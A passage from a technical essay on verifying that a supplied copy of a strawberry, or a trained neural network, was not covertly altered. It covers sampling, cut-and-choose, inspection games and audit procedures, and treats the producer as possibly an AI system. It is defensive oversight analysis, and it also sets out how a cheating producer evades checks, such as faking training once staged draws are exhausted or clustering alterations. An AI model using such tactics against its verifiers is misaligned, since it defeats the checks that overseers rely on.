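- The garden strawberry has eight sets of chromosomes. If the producer changes only one of the eight copies of a gene in one cell, the altered version makes up one copy in 8,000 in a pool of 1,000 cells. To stay at one in 1,000, the verifier has to use pools of 125 cells, which means 15,680 pools.
- A single altered cell may contain only one altered molecule. If half of the DNA is lost during extraction, the assay misses that molecule half the time. The evasion probability drops below 1% only when the fruit contains at least seven such molecules.
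- If each assay has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, testing 1,960 pools of an honest fruit gives at least one false alarm 86% of the time. The verifier should keep some DNA from every pool so that it can repeat the positive ones.

The greatest weakness is that the verifier has to specify which change to look for. A producer that expects a test for one gene can alter another. The verifier can choose genes after it has taken custody of the fruit, or test for many changes at once, but it can't test for every change that a capable producer might invent. Sequencing all of the DNA in a pool can pick up changes the verifier didn't specify, but ordinary sequencing machines misread about one letter in 1,000, so a real change in one cell out of 1,000 is hard to tell from a reading error.

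Grinding also destroys the structure. If the producer put a cell with the right DNA in the wrong place, or gave it an extra wall layer, the DNA in the tube would look normal. The verifier should therefore take its random sample for microscopy before grinding up the rest. Chemical fixatives damage DNA, so the verifier should freeze the tissue meant for DNA assays instead.

### Making spare copies

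All of the thorough tests destroy the tissue that they examine. If the customer wants an intact strawberry, the verifier can order several copies and destroy all but one:

1. The producer makes k copies and hands over all of them.
2. The verifier labels them, and a random draw picks one to keep.
3. The verifier examines every cell of the other k − 1 copies.
4. If it finds no altered cell in any of them, the customer gets the one that it kept.

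Cryptographers use a similar method called cut-and-choose. The producer makes k copies, and the verifier picks one at random to keep and examines the rest. A producer that alters two or more copies always fails, because the verifier examines at least one of them. Its best chance is to alter exactly one, which the verifier then keeps with probability 1/k. That probability is the same whether the producer alters one cell in the copy or a million.

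In Yudkowsky's version of the task, a verifier who destroyed one of the two strawberries, chosen by a coin toss, would catch a single altered fruit half the time. To reduce the chance of evasion to 1%, the producer has to make 100 copies and the verifier has to examine 99 of them completely. At the finest detail, that would take the five microscopes about 600,000 years. Checking computer chips this way is much more practical. The smallest chip in the search for swapped cells took 36 hours to image, so 99 of them would take the same microscope about five months.

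For strawberries, this is feasible only with faster tests that cover the whole fruit. If the verifier is worried about one specific change to a gene, it could grind up 99 fruits and test 1,960 pools from each, or about 194,000 pools. That is a very large job, but the customer gets a fresh strawberry that nobody has cut, frozen or fixed. If an X-ray scan left the fruit unharmed, the verifier could scan the one it meant to keep and wouldn't need spare copies.

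The 1/k figure depends on examining every cell with a test that never misses an altered one. A change that the test can't detect could be in all 100 copies, including the customer's. The method is also much weaker if the verifier examines only a sample of each copy. Suppose the verifier examines 299 cells in each of 99 fruits, and the producer alters 100 cells in every fruit it tampers with. The verifier then has only a 1.5% chance of catching each altered fruit it examines. The producer's best strategy is to alter about 65 of the 100 fruits, which gives it a 24% chance of passing the check and delivering an altered one.

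The verifier would have examined almost 30,000 cells in this way, using 99 years of microscope time. If it had examined the same number of cells in a single fruit with 100 altered cells, that fruit would have passed 22% of the time. When the verifier examines only some of the cells, the spare copies don't reduce its work, but they leave the customer with a fruit to eat.

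## How high a detection probability is enough

Most of the plans so far permit an evasion probability of 5% or 1%, by convention. The right figure depends on what the producer would gain by cheating, what it would lose if the verifier caught it, and how much harm an altered fruit would do. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) criticise a similar habit with false alarms. Medical and biological researchers usually set the false-alarm probability by convention, but in nuclear safeguards a false alarm can have serious consequences for both sides, so Avenhaus and Krieger want inspectors to account for those consequences explicitly.

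### When cheating pays

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s. In the simplest version, the producer gains G if an altered fruit passes and loses L if the verifier catches it. Honest work counts as zero. If the detection probability is q, cheating brings the producer an average of:

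(1 − q)G − qL

This is above zero when q is below G/(G + L). The threshold is 50% if the gain equals the loss, and 99% if the gain is 99 times the loss. The table gives the sample sizes for the running example of 1.96 million cells, assuming a perfect test.

| Gain compared with loss | Detection probability needed | Cells to examine, 1% altered | Cells to examine, 100 cells altered |
|---|---|---|---|
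| G = L/9 | 10% | 11 | about 2,100 |
| G = L | 50% | 69 | about 13,500 |
| G = 9L | 90% | 230 | about 45,000 |
| G = 19L | 95% | 299 | about 58,000 |
| G = 99L | 99% | 459 | about 88,000 |

A verifier who habitually accepts a 5% chance of missing a cheating producer is acting as if the producer could gain 19 times as much from cheating as it could lose. That may be far too cautious for a grower with a valuable reputation, or far too lax for a company that is about to close.

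The verifier has to apply the threshold to the smallest alteration that is worth G to the producer. If altering 100 cells is worth as much as altering 19,600, a producer facing a 69-cell check will alter 100, and the verifier will catch it about 0.35% of the time. The loss would then have to be about 280 times the gain to deter the producer.

A higher penalty can replace some of the examination. A check that catches only one cheat in ten is enough if the producer loses more than nine times as much when caught as it gains when not caught. But nobody can collect more than the producer has, so the customer may want a deposit before work starts.

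Only the ratio of G to L matters, though Avenhaus and Krieger warn that inspectors can often estimate these values only very roughly. The ratio also differs between producers. They recall a dispute at the IAEA in which the statistician Carl Bennett said administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem" when they wanted to use a detection probability in place of political judgements about several states with different incentives.

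### Announcing the plan

A verifier can do better by publishing its plans than by keeping them secret. Suppose that G = L and that the verifier loses 1 unit for each full check, which always catches an altered fruit, and 20 units for each altered fruit that passes.

If the verifier makes no binding promise, neither side can stick to one choice. A verifier who was sure that a fruit was unaltered would skip the check and save 1 unit. A producer who was sure that a fruit would not be checked would alter it, and a verifier who expected that would check. The game has one equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. In this equilibrium, the verifier checks half the fruits at random and the producer alters 5% of them. The verifier then loses an average of 1 unit per fruit, half from checks and half from altered fruits that pass.

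Now suppose the verifier publicly commits to checking half the fruits. The producer then neither gains nor loses on average by cheating, so the verifier should check slightly more than half. That makes honesty the producer's best choice, and the verifier's average loss falls to just over 0.5 units. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows more generally that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, an inspector who commits to the same probability as before does better, while the other side does no worse.

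Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The verifier must commit to what it announces, because once the producer behaves honestly, every check looks like wasted work and the verifier will be tempted to skip it. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify. For the strawberry, the registration document could promise a full check if the chosen beacon value falls in the lowest 51% of its range. Everyone would know the rule without knowing the outcome in advance. For the cells, the verifier can likewise publish its method and sample size as long as the draw remains unpredictable.

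The producer has no equivalent move, because it can hardly announce that it will cheat 5% of the time.

Avenhaus and Krieger point out that leadership has no effect in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Choosing which cells to examine is such a game, so publishing a uniform draw neither helps nor hurts the verifier. Leadership can help when some outcomes, such as false alarms, are bad for both sides.

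### What the threat depends on

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models a game in which the inspector announces a test procedure and the other side then decides what to do, knowing the procedure. Neither can change course afterwards, and both know the payoffs. A real producer may not fit this model.

The producer has to believe the announcement, because its own estimate of the detection probability is what deters it. If it thinks it has found an alteration the microscope can't show, it will put that estimate near zero, even if it is mistaken.

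The producer must also care about the penalty. A firm on the edge of bankruptcy may have nothing left to lose, and if the producer is an AI system, it may be unclear what would count as a loss to it.

Finally, the producer must not be able to secure its gain before the result arrives. If it keeps G even when caught, cheating brings it G − qL on average, and the threshold rises from G/(G + L) to G/L. With G = L, the verifier would need a detection probability of 100% instead of 50%. If the gain is any larger than the loss, no check can deter the producer. Since examining 299 cells takes about a year, the customer should not pay for the fruit or use it until the examination is finished.

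Nuclear inspectors plan for the delay between a theft and its detection. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a store with 100 sealed casks of spent fuel, where breaking one seal would give a thief enough plutonium for a bomb. A full inventory at the end of the year finds any broken seal, but the inspectors want to find it within six months on average. To do that, they can check 84 seals in one visit during the year, 50 in each of two visits, or 46 in each of three. With more visits, they check fewer seals each time but more in total, 100 over two visits and 138 over three.

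### Cheating once in a long series

People who favour moderate checks argue that these add up. If a producer cheats in each of r independent rounds, the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)^r

With a detection probability of only 10%, the chance of catching the producer at least once is 90% after 22 altered orders and 99% after 44. On average, nine altered fruits pass before the verifier catches one, so the producer does better on average not to cheat if the loss from being caught is more than nine times the gain from each fruit that passes. This is a good argument for an ordinary supplier that hopes to stay in business, and it requires checking only 11 cells per fruit.

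The history of nuclear verification gives it some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds of treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system of each kind. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But we can't tell from this record how many governments considered cheating and decided against it, or how many violations remain unknown. An earlier, weaker system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

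The formula also counts only the rounds in which the producer cheats. A producer that delivers 43 perfect strawberries and alters the 44th faces a detection probability of 10%, not 99%. It may have made the first 43 properly only to reach the order that matters to it.

Even a producer with no such plan has less to lose as the series nears its end. Suppose each honest order brings a profit of 1, undetected cheating adds 5, and a producer that fails a check loses all later orders. If the producer values those orders at their honest profit, a 10% chance of detection deters cheating while at least 45 orders remain. With five orders to go, the verifier needs a 50% chance. On the last order the producer has no future business to lose, so the customer needs a deposit or some other penalty.

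A fixed number of checks creates a similar problem if the producer can see when the verifier has used them up. Von Stengel's model covers a verifier who can make only one full check in a series of ten orders. If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating, the best plan is to check the first order with probability 1/11 and raise the probability gradually as fewer orders remain. Such a small threat is enough because a producer that waits will probably get a risk-free chance later. It stays honest until the verifier uses the check and then cheats, which happens in about 82% of such series. The verifier can avoid this by drawing separately for each order, with a probability of checking just over one half, but that takes about five checks on average instead of one.

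Saving a check for later isn't always best, however. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, imagine a company that can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day. In one example it has 20 truckloads and 20 days, the inspector can watch on only one day, and legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught. The inspector's best plan is to watch on the first day with probability one half, even though this may leave the other 19 days unguarded. The company can dump waste every day and carry on after getting caught, so a lower probability of inspection on the first day would make it worthwhile to dump that day's truckload.

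### The honest producer's losses

The risk that an honest copy fails weakens deterrence, because a producer that expects a penalty anyway has less reason to be honest. Let α be the chance that an honest fruit fails and f what the failure costs its producer. Avenhaus and Okada's equilibrium condition then gives a higher threshold:

q ≥ (G + fα)/(G + L)

In their model, a producer loses less from a wrong rejection than from getting caught cheating. A verifier who can't tell accident from intent may have to impose the same loss for both. The next table covers that case, with G = L. The honest producer alters 0.1% of cells by accident, and the cheat alters 1%. The last column gives the average advantage of honesty over cheating.

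| Cells examined | Honest fruit rejected | Altered fruit caught | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 7% | 50% | −0.07 L |
| 299 | 26% | 95% | 0.64 L |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 0.37 L |
| 2,995 | 95% | almost 100% | 0.05 L |

Checking 69 cells was enough in the simple game, but deterring this producer takes 77. The advantage of honesty is greatest at about 330 cells. Beyond that, each additional cell hurts the honest producer more than the cheat, who is already almost certain to fail. At 2,995 cells, the two can expect nearly the same result.

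*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on verification, notes that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest. One remedy is a milder penalty for alterations that look accidental. If the producer loses only a tenth of L for such an alteration, the advantage of honesty at 2,995 cells returns to about 0.9 L. The producer could then try to disguise deliberate alterations as accidents, so the verifier should reserve the milder penalty for kinds of alteration that would be of little use to a cheat.

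### When one bad fruit is too many

Deterrence is of little use if a single accepted fruit can do lasting harm, because a later penalty doesn't undo the harm. It also fails against a producer that has nothing to lose. In these cases the check has to find the alteration before anyone uses the fruit, and the permitted evasion probability should depend on the harm.

Let H be the harm from accepting an altered fruit and W the cost to the customer of rejecting a good one. If a is the prior probability that the producer altered the fruit, and β the evasion probability, the average loss from wrong decisions is:

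aHβ + (1 − a)Wα

More cells reduce β but increase α. With a = 10% and the same two producers as before, the sum is smallest at these sample sizes:

| Harm compared with a wrong rejection | Cells to examine | Evasion probability | Honest fruit rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 10W | 267 | 6.8% | 23% |
| H = 100W | 521 | 0.5% | 41% |
| H = 1,000W | 775 | 0.04% | 54% |
| H = 10,000W | 1,030 | 0.003% | 64% |

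The usual 5% is right only if accepting an altered fruit is about 13 times as bad as rejecting a good one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the verifier should be willing to reject more than half of good fruits. The calculation leaves out microscope time, and including it would reduce the sample somewhat.

The required detection probability also depends on the prior probability of alteration, though the prior does not affect the sample size much. Raising it from 10% to 50% adds about 243 cells to the sample size in each row.

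A verifier who has both reasons to check should calculate the sample size for each and use the larger. If G = L and the producer makes no accidental errors, checking 69 cells is enough to deter a 1% alteration. If that alteration could do 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the verifier needs to check several hundred cells, however reliable the producer has been.

Sometimes spot checks can't practically achieve the required detection probability. If 100 altered cells could do the harm, limiting the evasion probability to 0.5% would mean checking about 101,000 cells, which would take more than 300 years on the five microscopes. With that many cells checked, almost any accidental error rate would also make honest copies fail. The customer then needs a test that checks the whole fruit for that kind of alteration, or should not use the fruit where those 100 cells could do the harm.

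## A complete spot check worked through with numbers

Suppose a customer orders a copy of a strawberry with 1.96 million cells and wants a 99% chance of rejecting the copy if the producer has altered 0.1% of its cells, or 1,960. All the strawberry figures below are illustrative, since nobody has carried out such a check.

The verifier uses the quick test from earlier, with coarse electron-microscope images that reveal 90% of obvious alterations, such as a missing nucleus. It rejects the copy if even one altered cell remains after retesting. The formula for an imperfect test then gives a sample of 5,115 cells. With 1,960 cells altered, the sample contains about 5.1 of them on average, and the test flags about 4.6. The verifier compares each sampled cell with its partner in the original, so the five microscopes must image cells from both fruits, which takes about two months per fruit, or four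 months in total.

### From the original to the report

1. The verifier records the original. It scans the fruit with X-rays before the producer sees it, lets the producer study it under supervision, and scans it again to see whether anything has changed. Then it fixes the fruit chemically. The copy must match the original as it was at that moment.
2. The verifier publishes the tolerance, the test and the decision rule before the producer starts work. The rule allows no altered cells and one retest for each alarm.
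3. The producer hands over one finished copy. The verifier seals it, scans it and puts it in fixative. It leaves the fruit whole, although slabs would fix faster, because a single cut through the middle would sever about 18,000 cells. The sample would include almost 50 of those.
4. The verifier builds the sampling list from its own scan, numbers the cells from 1 to 1,960,000 and pairs each with one cell of the original. An unpaired cell fails the copy at this point. The verifier compares the counts region by region as well as in total. Bañuelos and Stark point out that one container can hold more ballots than the manifest lists and another fewer, even if the total is right. The surplus ballots can then never come up in the draw.
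5. The verifier registers the copy once, under the order number. Besides the seal numbers, the list's hash, the rules and the beacon time, the registration document names the program that will turn the seed into cell numbers and states what happens if the beacon misses that time. Independent witnesses sign the document, and the verifier publishes its hash.
6. Once the fixative has reached the middle of the fruit, the verifier waits for the beacon value named in the document, say the one for noon two days later. The prototype beacon at NIST, the US standards agency, posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value includes the hash of the one before, so even NIST can't change an old value without someone noticing.
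7. The program computes the locations. It hashes the registration document together with the beacon value to make the seed, then hashes the seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on to make a series of very large numbers. It divides each by 1,960,000 and adds one to the remainder, which gives a cell number. About seven numbers will repeat by chance, and the program skips those until it has 5,115 different cells.
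8. The verifier extracts and tests the selected cells. It plans the cuts only after seeing all the locations. If each cell touches about 14 others, the sample will contain about 90 pairs of neighbours, and careless removal of one could ruin the other. The examiner also gets practice cells, altered on purpose, without knowing which they are.
9. A second examiner retests each alarm once, mixed in with unflagged and practice cells, using images at the finest resolution. The finer images decide. They always show this kind of alteration, by assumption, so the retest leaves the sensitivity at 90%.
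10. The verifier counts every missing, torn or unreadable cell as altered.
11. The verifier reports the result, whether the copy passed or failed, along with every draw, alarm, retest and lost cell.

Steps 5 to 7 follow *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), which advises users to specify everything about a random value before it appears. In January 2025, the reference was still a draft that NIST said it was continuing to develop.

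Under the rule on lost cells, about 40% of perfect copies will fail if the verifier's own knife ruins one pair of cells in 10,000. To keep that failure rate below 5%, the knife can ruin no more than about one pair in 100,000.

A laboratory that can't work so cleanly needs a narrow exception, which it could model on pharmaceutical testing. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, lets a laboratory throw out a result only if someone observed and documented an event that could reasonably have caused it. An analyst who spills a sample must write that down immediately, and shouldn't finish the test just to see the result. The strawberry verifier could likewise excuse a lost pair if someone recorded the accident before anyone saw the images, and then examine the next cell the program selects. The registration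 document must list which accidents qualify.

### Changing one condition at a time

Each row of this table changes one condition of the example and assumes the producer fully exploits the change. The figures are again calculated for illustration.

| Condition changed | Chance of rejecting the altered copy | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | – |
| 10% of cells are unreachable, and the verifier leaves them off the list | 0% | another instrument for those cells |
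| 256 image fields of 20 neighbouring cells replace the separate draws | 23% | 4,603 fields, or about 92,000 cells |
| The producer alters only 20 cells | 4.6% | about 448,000 cells, or a test of the whole fruit |
| The test raises a false alarm for 0.05% of sound cells | 99% | blind retesting, to protect honest copies |
| The test is blind to the alteration | 0% | a different test |
| The producer gets five undisclosed attempts | 95% | one registered attempt, or 6,898 cells in each of five |

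The unreachable tenth of the fruit contains 196,000 cells, a hundred times as many as the producer needs, so even if the fruit passes, up to about 10.1% of it could be altered.

Fields of 20 cells have the same weakness as other blocks. The producer can put all its alterations into 98 of the 98,000 fields, and the verifier, who checks 256 fields, will usually miss them.

The verifier designed the sample to catch 1,960 altered cells, so a producer that alters only 20 isn't exploiting a mistake. An honest producer with 20 accidental alterations would also fail the check 4.6% of the time.

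At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a perfect copy raises about 2.6 alarms on average, so 92% of perfect copies would fail without retesting. Suppose the second examiner rechecks the flagged cells along with ten unflagged ones, and a copy fails if the examiner finds a fault in any of them. If the examiner wrongly finds fault with one sound cell in 1,000, only about 1% of perfect copies fail. The finer images add about a month of microscope time for both fruits.

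Faults in the check can also combine. Five undisclosed attempts raise the producer's chance of passing from 1% to about 5% if the verifier draws cells separately, and from 77% to 99.9% if the verifier draws them in fields of 20.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of arithmetic with experimental results. To check whether someone trained a neural network as claimed, a verifier divides the training into segments of 50 steps and reruns ten chosen at random. In the experiment, simulated cheats skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the training. The formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of them, respectively, will pass. Across three types of network, 31–49%, 2–4% and 0% passed.

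The 49% came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 cheating runs passed. In 21 of them, the draw missed every faked segment. Chance alone would produce that many misses in about one in 75 batches of 45 runs, and there were nine batches, so this is only weak evidence of a flaw in the draw. In the other run, the verifier drew a faked segment, but the cheat had trained honestly for the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the rerun's error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was that loose partly because the hardware didn't repeat its calculations exactly.

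A strawberry cell with an alteration in only one corner could pass in the same way. The 90% sensitivity therefore has to be measured on practice cells with alterations as small as the smallest that matter.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated cheats who ignored the draw, but warn that a cheat who watches it could do better. If the verifier reveals the draws in stages while training continues, the trainer can count them and, once all ten have appeared, fake the rest of the training without risk. A strawberry producer could do the same if it delivered the fruit in layers and the verifier sampled each layer on arrival. One remedy they suggest is to select each segment independently with the same probability, so that the trainer can't predict later draws from earlier ones. For the strawberry, that probability would be 0.26% per cell.

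### Signs that a check has gone wrong

The verifier should not report a pass until it has dealt with any of these:

- Someone changes the list after registration. Deleting one duplicate near the top shifts every later entry by one, so the same random numbers select almost entirely different cells. If the beacon value has not yet appeared, the verifier can amend the registration and include both versions in its report. After that, the registered list stands, and an entry with no cell behind it counts as altered.
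- The list has more entries than the fruit has cells. Bañuelos and Stark treat the equivalent in an election as a sign of ballot-box stuffing or another serious problem, and they offer no statistical remedy. The verifier should count again and find the cause before any draw.
- There has been more than one draw. The first one counts. The verifier asks every witness for all documents under the order number and lists them in the report. An odd choice of beacon time also needs an explanation. Kelsey and colleagues recommend noon as the default, to prevent hidden tries.
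- Lost cells come mostly from one region. Suppose the verifier has excused six losses, all from a region with a tenth of the cells. Unrelated accidents would all fall in that region about once in a million times. If the matching cells of the original survived the same preparation, the verifier should cancel the excuses and reject the copy. If both fruits lost cells there, it should report the region as unreachable.
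- The producer withdraws the copy after registration or asks for it back. The copy fails.
- The examiner misses too many practice cells. A test with 90% sensitivity should flag about 45 of 50, and would flag 38 or fewer less than 1% of the time. When an instrument malfunctions, FDA wants laboratories to identify all the data from the suspect period and not use them. The verifier should image the affected cells again from the same slices, without a new draw.
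- A flagged cell gets more tests than the rule allows. FDA calls repeating a test until it passes "testing into compliance", and also objects to averaging a failed result with later ones. If a cell measures 8.4% too large and two more tests give 7.8% and 7.5%, the average of 7.9% falls within an 8% tolerance and hides the failure. The verifier should go by the one permitted retest and report all the results. It also can't dismiss a cell as an outlier, since a single odd cell is what it is looking for.
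- An extracted piece doesn't match the scan of its location. Nguyen and colleagues note that a trainer could submit segments from one training run and the finished model from another, unless the verifier checks that they connect. The strawberry verifier can compare the cell walls around each extracted cell with the registered scan. If they differ and a labelling error doesn't explain it, someone may have swapped the tissue, and the copy fails.

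### A model report

The verifier's report form needs a space for each fact a reader would need to repeat the selection. Liu and Tsai attribute the missing build settings of quantized language models partly to a file format that has no field for them. The form also needs a space for untested parts. The labelled cross section in Strawberry Center's *Strawberry anatomy* (2025) includes three parts that this sampling list omits: the achenes, the calyx (the green cap) and the stalk.

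If no cell counts as altered, the summary could read as follows, with the example's illustrative figures:

> We examined 5,115 receptacle cells, selected in a single random draw from a registered list of 1,960,000, and, after retesting, found none altered. If at least 0.1% of the listed cells had been altered in ways that our test detects at least 90% of the time, a check like this would have passed the strawberry no more than 1% of the time. This assumes that the list was complete, that nobody could predict or influence the draw, and that the strawberry did not change after registration. We did not test the achenes, calyx or stalk, the spaces between cells, or the DNA sequence, and we would probably have missed an alteration of only 20 cells.
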